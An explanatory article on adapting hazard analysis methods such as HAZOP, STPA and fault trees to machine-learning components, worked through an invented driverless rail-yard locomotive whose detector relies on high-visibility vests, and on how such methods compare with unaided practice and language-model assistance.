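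| HILLS | The vehicle, the training process and the model | Guide words for each level | Collection and labelling | Causes and mitigations |
| HAZOP of the diabetes records | Training data | Standard guide words | Single features and missing values | Possible harm to patients |
| Data hazard analysis | Attributes of planned data | "What if this is absent or wrong?" | Before collection | Priorities for collection |
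| ML FMEA | Eleven development steps | Guide words such as "missing" | From the data request onwards | Ranked process failures |

HILLS is the broadest of these methods, but its worksheets do not include counting the training images or testing whether a suspected cause is real. A team can add those steps and borrow prompts from the other methods. The example below does this for a driverless locomotive in a rail yard; the scenario and its numbers are invented.

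### From the brakes back to the film crew

The locomotive moves wagons at 4 metres per second (14 km/h) and must stop for workers on the track. It takes one second to react, then slows by 0.5 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance is

4 × 1 + 4² ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 20 metres

To leave a margin, the designers require the camera system to report anyone on the track at least 30 metres ahead.

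The team first states the hazard: the locomotive keeps moving towards a person on the track who is too close for it to stop in time. The team writes "person" instead of "worker" because the locomotive could also hit a visitor.

Next, the team maps the flow from data to action:

1. The developers request "pictures of yard workers".
2. A crew films the day shift.
3. Annotators draw a box around each person.
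4. The developers train a detector on the pictures.
5. The detector reports people ten times a second.
6. A tracker confirms a person after three reports in five frames.
7. The brake controller stops the locomotive.

The team then applies guide words, working backwards from the brakes.

| Stage | Guide word | Deviation | What the team asks next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake controller | No | It gives no stop command | Did the tracker confirm a person? |
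| Detector | No | It reports nobody during the whole approach | Which people does it miss? |
| Labels | Part of | Annotators skip people half hidden by wagons | What was their rule? |
| Film | Less | Few people appear without high-visibility vests | How many, and who? |
| Film | As well as | Nearly every person comes with a vest | Has the model learned the vest? |

A correct output can also contribute to a hazard. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Gupta, 2020) summarises a NASA paper that treats this as a separate category. In its example, some lane markings have disappeared, and a car accurately follows the remaining ones into the wrong lane. In the yard, the detector might correctly place a worker beside the track a second before the worker steps onto it. The team therefore adds a row for people who are about to cross.

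The team also lists triggering conditions for each suspected weakness. For the vest, these include a visitor in a dark coat, a rucksack that covers the vest, and a vest black with grease. The team can find more in a real data set, *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025), which shows amateur actors, with and without warning jackets, filmed from a locomotive at a German test centre. The actors include children, elderly people, someone lying on the rails and someone in a kangaroo costume. The crew filmed on a single day in April and recorded nothing at night, so for a yard that works at night the team would have to add darkness to the list.

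### What else predicts a person?

The sneak-circuit question is what else in the data predicts the label. To answer it for vests, the developers cut 20,000 regions out of the training images and count them in a cross-table.

| | Vest visible | No vest visible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 7,920 | 80 | 8,000 |
| No person | 40 | 11,960 | 12,000 |
| Total | 7,960 | 12,040 | 20,000 |

The 40 vests without people are hanging on hooks and fences. A program that only looked for vests would be right in 7,920 + 11,960 = 19,880 regions, or 99.4 per cent, but it would miss all 80 people without vests. As with the snow behind the bears, training on this data does little to make the model learn anything harder, such as the shape of a body.

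The table shows only that the shortcut was available. The model may have learned body shapes anyway.

Separate totals for people and vests cannot replace the cross-table. In *Target Detection of Safety Protective Gear Using the Improved YOLOv5*, Liu and Qin (2024) counted 7,974 people and 7,884 reflective vests in a public set of pictures from railway construction sites. If nobody has two vests, at least 90 people have none. The true number could be much higher, because workers sometimes hang vests nearby instead of wearing them, and those vests are counted too.

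The team should ask the same question about anything the developers did to the pictures. Tagiew and colleagues left their actors' faces unblurred because a model could learn to detect blur instead of people if the two always appeared together. Their safety rule that the train must always move away from the actors may have created another shortcut, because people appear smaller as each video goes on. A model that uses the sequence of frames could learn to expect this, but a person in danger appears larger as the train approaches. Tagiew and colleagues warn against using the dataset for such models when the train moves forward.

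### From a suspicion to a data requirement

"Too few people without vests" is too vague for a film crew to act on. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for deriving data requirements from safety requirements. Its six stages are scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the team gathers evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that the component is safe enough in its setting.

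Their illustration is the stop-sign detector that Hawkins also uses. From its three safety requirements, Paterson and colleagues derive two requirements for the model. It must reach an average precision of at least 0.90, and it must do so throughout a listed range of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Five data requirements follow:

- The pictures must resemble those from the vehicle's own camera.
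- They must show signs used on UK roads.
- Each box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it.
- Every type of sign must appear equally often.
- The data must include every workable combination of the listed conditions.

When the developers in the illustration check the data against this list, they find that the pictures come from Germany, so they remove signs that don't apply in the UK. They also find too few samples with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. The example shows how to find and fill such a gap, but Paterson and colleagues do not compare a model's results before and after the addition, so it doesn't show what effect the added samples have.

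The last requirement is demanding because three conditions have four levels each and the other three have three levels each, which gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones.

In the yard, the chain might run as follows.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Locomotive | Stop before reaching any person on the track |
| Camera system | Confirm the person at least 30 metres ahead |
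| Trained component | Cause a late confirmation in no more than 1 approach in 100, with or without a vest, by day and at night |
| Data | Show at least 2,000 people without vests, from at least 100 recordings and 40 individuals; include empty vests on hooks |

AMLAS separates balance, the number of samples in each class, from completeness, which is how well the data covers the listed conditions. The yard's pictures could pass a balance check on people and background while almost everyone in them wears a vest. A completeness check would reveal the gap only if someone had listed clothing as a condition, and the sneak question gives the team a reason to list it.

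Label errors need requirements too. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) turns each concern, such as inaccurate labels, into goals and then into checkable requirements. It demonstrates this on the track detector of a driverless regional train.

The limit of 1 in 100 should come from the risk the yard's operator can accept. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) offers an initial method for deriving a trained component's performance requirements from an aircraft's safety targets. Engineers had previously divided such targets only among hardware components.

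### Counting the slice

The 80 people without vests turn out to be two visitors in three recordings. The detector has seen two coats, not 80.

Video often makes a data set look larger than it is. The *RailGoerl24* data set has 12,205 frames but only 61 sequences, and successive frames are 0.6 seconds apart. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) notes that FRSign, a set of 105,352 railway signal images, has a much smaller effective size because so many frames repeat. The team should therefore count recordings, places and individuals as well as boxes.

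Some measures of data quality would miss the problem. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses "2-projection coverage", the share of all pairs of conditions that occur at least once. None of the four cells in the vest table is empty, so the yard's data would score 100 per cent. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that a single image is enough for a pair to count as covered, and suggest also checking how often each scenario occurs.

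Their own railway test shows another limit, which is that coverage is measured only against the labels on the list. A public image set covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, but its weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with no fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, a track-finding model's mean intersection over union fell from 57.68 to 43.87 per cent.

They take such a drop as a sign that the new test data are useful, because the data expose a weakness. But a drop alone can mislead. Random noise pushed the same model's score below 5 per cent. Before spending effort on that result, a team would need to check whether its camera could ever produce that much noise.

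### What 300 clean tests prove

The developers now test the detector with dummies on the track. Each test is one approach, and it counts as a miss if the tracker has not confirmed the dummy by the 30-metre mark. The first 300 approaches produce no misses.

The true miss rate could still be about 1 per cent. If it is p, the chance of n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent, so a team with a detector that misses one person in 100 would still get a clean run about one time in 20. To find the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, set the chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

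p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 300 tests, the rule gives 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications so far, for samples of more than 30 patients. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers: 29 clean trials to show a rate below 10 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent.

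The rule also works for subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains this for drug side effects by age or sex. Suppose only three of the 300 dummies had no vest.

| Slice | Approaches | Misses | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vest | 297 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Without vest | 3 | 0 | 63% |

The clean run says almost nothing about people without vests. (With three tests, the short rule would give 100 per cent, so the table uses the exact formula.)

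To support a 1 per cent limit for that slice, the team needs about 300 independent approaches without vests, which take 50 hours at ten minutes each. The dummies, coats, places and light have to vary, because 300 approaches to the same dummy in the same coat are close to one test repeated. With one miss, the team needs 473 approaches to support the same limit. Running 300 tests for each of the 1,728 combinations in the stop-sign example would take 518,400 tests, so a team has to choose the slices where an error matters most.

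Counting each frame as a separate test would make the evidence look much stronger than it is, because frames from one recording are not independent. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied detectors that find cars with a laser scanner. They tested whether a limit on false detections that was met in one condition still held in another, such as rain or long distance. The test can show that the limit holds, show that it fails, or be inconclusive. When they counted frames, they found that some limits failed in rain and at long distance. But when they counted recordings instead, neither of two widely used driving data sets was large enough to show that any target limit held or failed.

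### Confirming the cause

The team runs 300 approaches to dummies without vests, and the detector misses the dummy in 75 of them, or 25 per cent. The team then repeats each approach with the same dummy, place and light but adds a vest, and the detector misses the dummy in three, so clothing is a triggering condition.

The training data are still only a suspected cause. Dark coats may simply be hard to see against dark gravel, in which case a better camera would help more than new pictures.

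*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a similar test of real cars. Researchers drove three models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a dummy crossing the road in the dark, and changed its clothes between runs. The table gives the average speed reduction with low beams and weak lighting (10 lux) at the crossing.

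| Car | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |

Reflective strips, which help human drivers recognise a moving person, stopped the Honda and the Mazda from braking at all. The researchers could not say why. The strips might have confused the sensors, or the training pictures might have contained few people who wore them, and a test of the finished car cannot show which. *AAA*, an AASHTO Journal article on tests by the US motoring organisation of that name, also describes mixed effects at night, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The yard therefore cannot assume that its detector will reliably detect people in vests. A vest that helps detection by day might prevent it under floodlights, so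 the team needs night-time pictures of people with and without vests.

Unlike IIHS, the yard's developers can retrain their detector. They film new scenes in which each person appears once with a vest and once without, then train three versions with the same settings.

| Training data | Misses in 300 approaches without vests |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 75 (25%) |
| Original, plus 2,000 new boxes, all with vests | 69 (23%) |
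| Original, plus 2,000 new boxes, none with vests | 6 (2%) |

The second version is the control because it has as many new pictures as the third, from the same places and of the same people. Extra variety alone therefore explains little of the third version's improvement. If both new versions had improved equally, the cause would have been a general shortage of varied pictures. If neither had improved, the team would have looked at the camera or the model's design. Because training involves chance, the developers should train each version several times to check that the difference persists.

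With the new pictures, the vest rule is right in only 19,880 of 22,000 regions, or 90.4 per cent, so a model that relies on it now makes more errors.

### Repairing and repeating

Five of the six remaining misses happen at dusk. The developers film more people at dusk, retrain, and run another 300 approaches without vests. These approaches have to be new because the developers used the earlier ones to decide what to film. They also repeat the tests with vests and count false alarms, since retraining can make other results worse.

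Each additional slice adds a chance of a lucky clean run. With five slices, each tested at 95 per cent confidence, the risk that at least one limit is wrong can reach 25 per cent. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, the team must test each slice at 99 per cent confidence, which takes 459 clean approaches per slice instead of 299.

The best repair may lie outside the data. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) proposes using failures to reconsider the requirements for the data, the model and the whole system together. In the yard, halving the speed to 2 metres per second would cut the stopping distance from 20 metres to 6. The detector could then confirm a person much later, when they appear larger in the picture.

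To compare such repairs, the team can put the detector's weaknesses into the same fault tree as broken parts. Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, describes how the German company Siemens does this with "component fault and deficiency trees". A deficiency is a weakness combined with its triggering condition, such as "the detector relies on vests, and the person has none". Each component has its own small tree, and engineers join the trees along the connections between components. They then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the hazard. For a locomotive with a camera and a laser scanner, these might include:

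- the brakes fail
- the camera fails and the scanner fails
- the person has no vest, the detector relies on vests, and the scanner fails
- the person has no vest, the detector relies on vests, and the person is lying below the scanner's beam

No part is broken in the last combination, so a conventional fault tree would probably leave it out.

Zeller tried the method on a small rover that detects pedestrians with a camera and measures distance with ultrasound, and planned to use it for a driverless regional train. According to the slides, nobody yet has a way to assign a probability to a deficiency. The yard's tests supply part of that probability, a limit on how often the detector misses people without vests. The share of people on the track who have no vest has to come from observing the yard. If that share is 5 per cent and the detector misses at most 1 per cent of these people, the deficiency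 affects at most 0.05 per cent of encounters.

Combining two safeguards requires more care, as it did with the underwater vehicle's detector and acoustic guidance. Suppose the camera misses at most 1 per cent of people without vests and the scanner misses at most 10 per cent. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same person at most 0.1 per cent of the time, but *R-BED* advises using the worst case, 1 per cent, until someone has shown that they are independent. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), which concerns driverless freight trains, includes simultaneous perception faults in the detector's two channels as a branch of its fault tree. Simultaneous misses by two cameras whose models learned from the same pictures of people in vests would belong on that branch.

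Ordinary fault trees also treat an event as either happening or not. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024) add patterns of errors over time, which would let the yard's engineers distinguish a single missed frame from a long run of missed frames. *SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (2025) uses fuzzy logic because the conditions that affect perception are so interrelated. In fuzzy logic, a condition such as dusk can be partly true.

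### When nobody can inspect the original data

So far the yard's developers have had access to all the training pictures. Many teams, however, start from a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained on a large collection, and adjust it with a smaller set of their own. Sahu and Carlan's track-finding model started from values learned on ImageNet, a public photograph collection. Paterson and colleagues suggest starting the stop-sign detector from a network used in a self-driving truck, because the two vehicles encounter similar scenes. This relies on an assumption about the truck network's training pictures, which the new team may never have seen.

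If the supplier keeps the training data secret, the yard's developers can't cross-tabulate vests in the pictures or check the labels. They can still run every test that needs only the finished model. IIHS found the effect of reflective strips without access to any car maker's training data. Patel and Jung's test also starts with a trained detector and needs only labelled recordings from each condition.

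If the pre-trained model already detects people, the developers can also check whether the weakness came with it by testing it before they add their own pictures. If it misses 4 per cent of people without vests and the adjusted version misses 25 per cent, the yard's pictures or the way the developers adjusted the model caused most of the misses. If both versions miss 25 per cent, the weakness was probably there from the start, and the developers could try a pre-trained model from another supplier.

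The retraining experiment still works with the yard's own pictures. If adding 2,000 examples of people without vests reduces the misses to 2 per cent, the retraining has fixed the problem, even though nobody can say what the supplier's collection lacked. But the fix may work only for coats like those in the new pictures, so the final tests need clothes that appear in none of them.

Test pictures must also be new, because AMLAS requires verification data that are independent of development. A team cannot be sure that public pictures are independent, since the supplier may have trained on them. Fresh recordings from the yard avoid this problem.

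Rejecting the model's uncertain answers as a safeguard can backfire. In Patel and Jung's experiments, the thresholds that still met the limit on false detections in a new condition also rejected most of the correct detections. In the yard, rejecting a correct detection means the brake controller gets no signal that a person is there. An uncertain detection should slow the locomotive instead.

A separate safeguard is often the better choice, and the team can measure its effect without knowing how the model was trained. *R-BED* recommends running the same tests with the safeguard on and off, then comparing the upper limit on the failure rate with the safeguard on to the lower limit with it off. Suppose the locomotive fails to stop in time for 75 of 300 dummies with the scanner off and for none with it on. The lower limit with the scanner off is about 21 per cent and the upper limit with it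 on is 1 per cent, so the scanner prevents at least about 95 per cent of these failures in the conditions tested.

These tests can reveal only weaknesses that someone thought to test for, and when a supplier keeps its training data secret, the developers lose one of the best sources of ideas for what to test. They should therefore ask the supplier for whatever it will disclose, such as the countries, seasons and times of day the data cover and the rules its annotators followed. AMLAS mainly addresses conventional trained components such as image classifiers, not large language models, whose training data are far harder to describe in this way.

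The purchase contract should also require the supplier to announce every new version of the model, because a new version may rely on vests again and the 300 clean approaches would not count as evidence about it.

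## How the methods compare with unaided industry practice

The rail yard's developers used guide words, a cross-table and several hundred test runs to find that coats were missing from the training pictures. Another team might have found this by looking through the pictures for an afternoon. Judging what the adapted methods add therefore requires comparing them with unaided practice, meaning hazard identification as engineers normally do it.

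### What engineers do now

Many AI teams seem to work without a formal method. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people for half an hour each, including a start-up founder, the safety lead of a large autonomous-vehicle company and a university teacher. Only one described a formal process that their company tracked.

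The interviewees gave several reasons. One company liked a new hazard analysis method but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Some organisations avoided looking for hazards so that nobody could blame them for what they found. Teams kept records in spreadsheets, which someone had to update by hand each time the software changed. One team left its designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". The teacher covered fault trees in class but saw no sign that students used them afterwards.

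Eight interviews can't show how common these practices are. The researchers approached 37 people through personal connections and referrals, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in safety than most. But some companies with good processes may have kept quiet for legal reasons. Two interviewees asked to see the questions in advance to make sure they could discuss the subject.

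Practice is more formal in regulated industries. For automated driving, Hawkins names HAZOP and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as the two most common techniques. In STPA, analysts draw the system as a set of controllers and the things they control, then ask when giving, withholding or mistiming a command could lead to harm. An adapted HAZOP might do much better than a start-up's spreadsheet but no better than a car maker's ordinary HAZOP, so any comparison has to specify the baseline.

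### The HSE's case for new guide words

Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, explains why an ordinary HAZOP might miss hazards in trained components. Engineers designed the method for systems that always respond to the same input in the same way. Chambers points out that trained components depend on their training data, that attackers can fool them, and that their performance can decline as their surroundings change. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) funded the work, but the slides don't necessarily reflect its policy.

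The proposal adds guide words and applies them to a small self-driving vehicle that carries parts around a factory.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space | Glare; a sensor that has drifted out of calibration |
| Bias amplification | It detects some objects, such as dark ones, less reliably | Too little variety in the training data |
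| Overconfidence | It tries to squeeze past an obstacle | Nobody checked the model's confidence scores properly |
| Drift | Its movements become erratic over time | Changes in the factory; ageing equipment |
| Generalisation failure | It responds wrongly to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles | Too few unusual scenes in training |

These words remind a team of problems a chemical engineer might not know about. But "bias amplification" is closer to a diagnosis than a prompt, and a team could reach the same row by applying the ordinary word "less" to the detection of dark objects. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi and colleagues go further than Chambers and call even the HAZOP variants for computer systems "obsolete". Neither work measures how many hazards a team misses with the old guide words.

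Chambers also adapts layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each safeguard fails. In one example, drift in the model would cause a collision once in ten years if nothing intervened. An anomaly detector, an operator's remote override and an emergency stop button each fail one time in ten, and a separate laser-based system fails one time in 100:

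0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000001 collisions a year

This is ten times lower than the target of 0.00001. However, according to the worksheet, the anomaly detector may fail together with the main model if both were trained on similar data. If they always fail together, the collision rate only just meets the target. The override and the stop button both need an alert operator, and if one tired person fails to use either, the collision rate is ten times the target.

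Chambers describes the case study as "practical evidence" for the approach. The study shows that an engineer can fill in the worksheets, which the slides label "conceptual". No other engineers analysed the same vehicle without the new guide words, so the study provides no evidence that the guide words help engineers find more hazards.

### No direct trial

No published trial appears to have compared practitioners who used an adapted HAZOP or sneak analysis on a trained component with others who analysed the same component without it. It is therefore not known which group would find more training faults.

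Some studies compare established methods with one another. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Lynas and Haight assess four methods, including STPA, on three cases such as self-driving haulage. They ask which methods best identify risks in human-machine interaction and which methods users accept, but not whether a team can find a gap in training data.

*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) relies on expert judgement instead of a trial. The experts concluded that HAZOP and STPA cover, or could be extended to cover, dangers that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, and that FMEA does not and could not. They did not assess how well any method covers these dangers.

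### Three robots and one workshop

The nearest quantitative comparison concerns robots. In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, Guiochet (2016) applies guide words to diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for describing what software does. The diagrams list the conditions that must hold before, during and after a task, or show the messages that pass between a person and the robot.

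One of the robots helps frail patients to stand up and walk. One condition for standing up is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and may fall. The task has nine conditions, and six guide words apply to each, which gives 54 deviations to consider.

The table adds up the results for both kinds of diagram.

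| | Mobile robot arm | Walking aid | Factory co-worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations the analyst could interpret | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Interpreted deviations that led to a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Distinct hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a month of one person's work. The analysts interpreted 45 per cent of the deviations for the robot arm but only 6 per cent for the factory co-worker, even though the co-worker had the most hazards. The length of a worksheet is therefore a poor measure of success. A different analyst worked on each robot, so the variation may reflect differences between the analysts as much as differences between the robots.

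For the walking aid, Guiochet compares these results with a preliminary hazard analysis, a workshop in which a safety analyst and robotics experts listed hazards together. HAZOP-UML found every hazard from the workshop and some new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The analyst also applied guide words to a diagram of the robot's operating modes, which yielded recommendations for another 161 deviations but no new hazards.

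This comparison is encouraging but not controlled. The HAZOP-UML analyst had detailed diagrams and perhaps far more time than the workshop participants. If the analyst had also seen the workshop's list, finding the same hazards would have been easy. The comparison also omits false leads. Guiochet belongs to the laboratory that developed HAZOP-UML.

It is also weak evidence about training faults. Guiochet notes that the diagrams and tables don't explicitly record the robot's surroundings, such as the light level. An analyst of the warehouse truck could work through every message between the detector and the brakes without considering a dim aisle.

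### Weaknesses of HAZOP itself

A badly run HAZOP would make a poor baseline, because almost any alternative would look good beside it. In *HAZOP failure*, Feltoe (2013) draws on personal experience to argue that the leader is mainly responsible for a study's quality, but that organisational failings can also spoil it. Alhadiyah, who works for a Kuwaiti petrochemical company, writes that a HAZOP of a large plant can take weeks or months and depends heavily on the team's experience.

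HAZOP has many kinds of weakness, and even a careful team can't be certain it has identified every important scenario, so operators need to keep learning from near misses once the plant is running. Primatech, a training and software company, offers guidance on these weaknesses and points to Paul Baybutt's 2015 article *A critique of the Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) study*.

The adapted methods have these problems too, and may make some of them worse. Every new guide word adds combinations for the team to consider, and a tired team may miss an obvious hazard near the end of a long list. A fair trial would have to account for this effect.

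### STPA as a rival

Supporters of STPA argue that it finds more than older methods because it looks for unsafe interactions between parts that all work correctly. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), people often consider the causes it finds a "superset" of those that classical techniques find. This advantage is clearest over methods that look for broken parts. HAZOP and sneak analysis can already find some of the same problems. Guiochet objects that STPA doesn't model scenarios of use, and that treating a robot's user as a "controller" is unclear.

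*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems: a warning system for infections in premature babies, an insulin pump controller and image generators for storyboards. It includes the people who make the data and the model among the controllers. For the image generators, this revealed a missing feedback loop. The people who use a dataset often have no way to report problems to the group that collected it. An FMEA of the training steps might reveal the same gap, but STPA also shows who could fix it.

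The lead author carried out all three analyses, then checked the hazards against earlier research and with experts. The preparation varied from one preliminary meeting and a published article for the warning system to eight months of regular meetings for the insulin pump. Rismani and colleagues used a trial with students in a graduate course to improve the resulting guide, but did not compare them with students who worked without it. They acknowledge that the result depends on the analyst, and suggest that several analysts work on the same system and compare their lists.

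*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, 2025) goes as far as changing the training. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with rewards for good results. Senczyszyn used a version of STPA together with tests that disturb the trained program. Adding wind to the training raised the program's success rate from 55 to 95 per cent. This is good evidence that the training lacked something important, but it doesn't show that anyone needed STPA to think of wind, since an experienced engineer might have tried it first.

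### When "unaided" includes a language model

An engineer without any special method can now ask a language model for a list of hazards. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, did this with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o for an app that recommends walking trails. The model helped them list 20 groups with an interest in the app and 145 losses those groups might suffer. It then produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, and merged them into 50 under human supervision.

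Some of the 50 entries were useful surprises, such as sending walkers to a trail during hazardous conditions. Others, such as the lack of a central dashboard, describe a missing feature more than a danger. This was one worked example in a position paper, so it shows that lists have become easy to produce, but not that they are complete or that most entries are right.

Earlier tests of accuracy gave mixed results. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, summarises several of them:

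- Diemert and Weber (2023) found useful information in 64 per cent of a model's answers.
- Charalampidou and colleagues (2024) found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 listed in an STPA.
- S. Qi and colleagues (2025) tested four models on HAZOP and judged only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios valid.

Newer models have overtaken those in these tests, so the figures are a poor guide to what an engineer would get today. The choice of model also matters. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool around language models and used it to analyse its own design. With a strong pair of models, the analysis included 26 of 29 safety principles for such tools, compared with 15 for a weaker pair. They checked for the principles by searching for certain wording, so a model could score well without analysing the problem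 deeply.

The same tool, run with models from five companies, listed 45 to 183 unsafe commands per system. It creates a blank entry for every combination of command and type of error, and the model must fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. This resembles a guide-word worksheet, so an engineer who uses the tool is in effect using a structured method.

HAZOP teams are also trying out language models. *AI-assisted HAZOP* describes a study of a portable water-production system, in which system experts reviewed the model's output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of research on language models in safety engineering, finds that some researchers now split an analysis into smaller tasks instead of asking the model for all of it at once.

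Siddique argues that the order of work matters more than the model. An engineer who starts from a model's draft may spend most of the time checking it and little time looking for what it left out. Suppose an engineer alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and a model alone finds 65 per cent. If the model goes first, Siddique calculates

0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.68

The engineer's chance of finding something the draft missed starts at 0.85. Four things reduce it, each multiplying it by the figure in brackets. The draft narrows the engineer's thinking (0.8), checking the draft leaves 30 per cent of the effort for new ideas (0.3), the engineer drops some ideas that the model didn't produce (0.7), and managers shorten the schedule (0.6).

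If the engineer goes first and the model then looks for gaps, the result is

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90

Here the model finds 65 per cent of what the engineer missed. This figure is reduced because the engineer's list narrows the model's search and the engineer rejects some good suggestions.

Siddique chose these factors as illustrations, so the drop to 68 per cent is a prediction rather than a finding. A field experiment that Siddique cites gives some support to the general concern. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) studied 758 consultants and found that AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks that the AI did badly. Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers work under each arrangement.

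### A fair test

A trial would need at least four groups: usual practice and the adapted method, each with and without a language model. If the method helps only engineers who work without a model, they might get the same benefit by asking a model instead.

The organisers could run the trial as follows:

1. Someone with no stake in the method trains a component with deliberate faults, such as no pictures taken at dusk, or labels that leave out half-hidden people. Tests confirm that each fault causes errors.
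2. The organisers assign practising engineers to teams at random and don't tell them how many faults there are.
3. Every team gets the same documents, the same access to the data and the same number of hours. Time spent learning the method counts towards the total.
4. An assistant rewrites all the entries in one format and removes the guide words, so the scorers can't tell which group wrote them.
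5. The scorers count the faults each team found and the false leads it produced.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes similar exercises for people who make decisions about AI systems. In one, they use HAZOP guide words to look for problems, with a 90-minute limit and no automated help. In another, they look for two or three errors planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are.

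The person who plants the faults should not choose them from the method's guide words, since that would favour the teams that use the method. Records of real failures would be a better source. Scorers should count an entry as a find only if it names the situation missing from the training data, because "insufficient training data" would match almost any planted fault.

False leads matter because someone has to investigate them. In this invented result, the component has ten planted faults.

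| | Usual practice | Adapted method |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 12 | 40 |
| Planted faults found | 5 | 7 |
| Other real faults found | 1 | 3 |
| False leads | 6 | 30 |

The scorers have to test every entry that doesn't match a planted fault, because the component may have real faults that nobody planted. Here the adapted method finds four more real faults but adds 24 false leads. If each false lead takes two hours to rule out, that is 12 hours of work for each extra fault. This would be a small amount of work for a locomotive but perhaps too much for a trail app.

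The total also doesn't show which faults each group found. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an AI system with a low detection rate can still improve safety if it detects hazards that people overlook. The same applies to a method. If usual practice finds faults 1 to 6 and the adapted method finds faults 6 to 9, the adapted method finds four faults to usual practice's six, but a company that used both would find nine.

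Such a trial would be expensive. Suppose the number of faults found has a standard deviation of two between teams, and the method adds two faults on average. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the organisers would need about 16 teams in each group. With four engineers per team, comparing two groups would take about 128 engineers. This may be one reason nobody seems to have run such a trial.

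### Estimating what both teams missed

Unlike in a trial with planted faults, nobody knows how many faults a real project has, but two teams can estimate the total from how much their lists of faults overlap. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose team A finds 22 hazards and team B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Team A found 10 of team B's 15 hazards, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the hazards, the total is

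22 × 15 ÷ 10 = 33

The two lists contain 22 + 15 − 10 = 27 different hazards, so the teams have missed about six.

This works only if one team finding a hazard doesn't make it more likely that the other team found it too. Teams that use the same guide words break this condition, because the words lead both teams toward the same hazards and away from the same others. In the invented case below, the true number of hazards is 54.

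| | Hazards | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide words point to them | 24 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Guide words don't | 30 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 54 | 22 | 15 | 10 |

For the hazards in the first row, the formula gives the right answer, 20 × 12 ÷ 10 = 24. But the teams see only the bottom row and calculate 33. They think they have missed six hazards when they have missed 27. Two teams that start from the same language model's draft would have a similar problem, since anything the model leaves out is likely to be missing from both lists.

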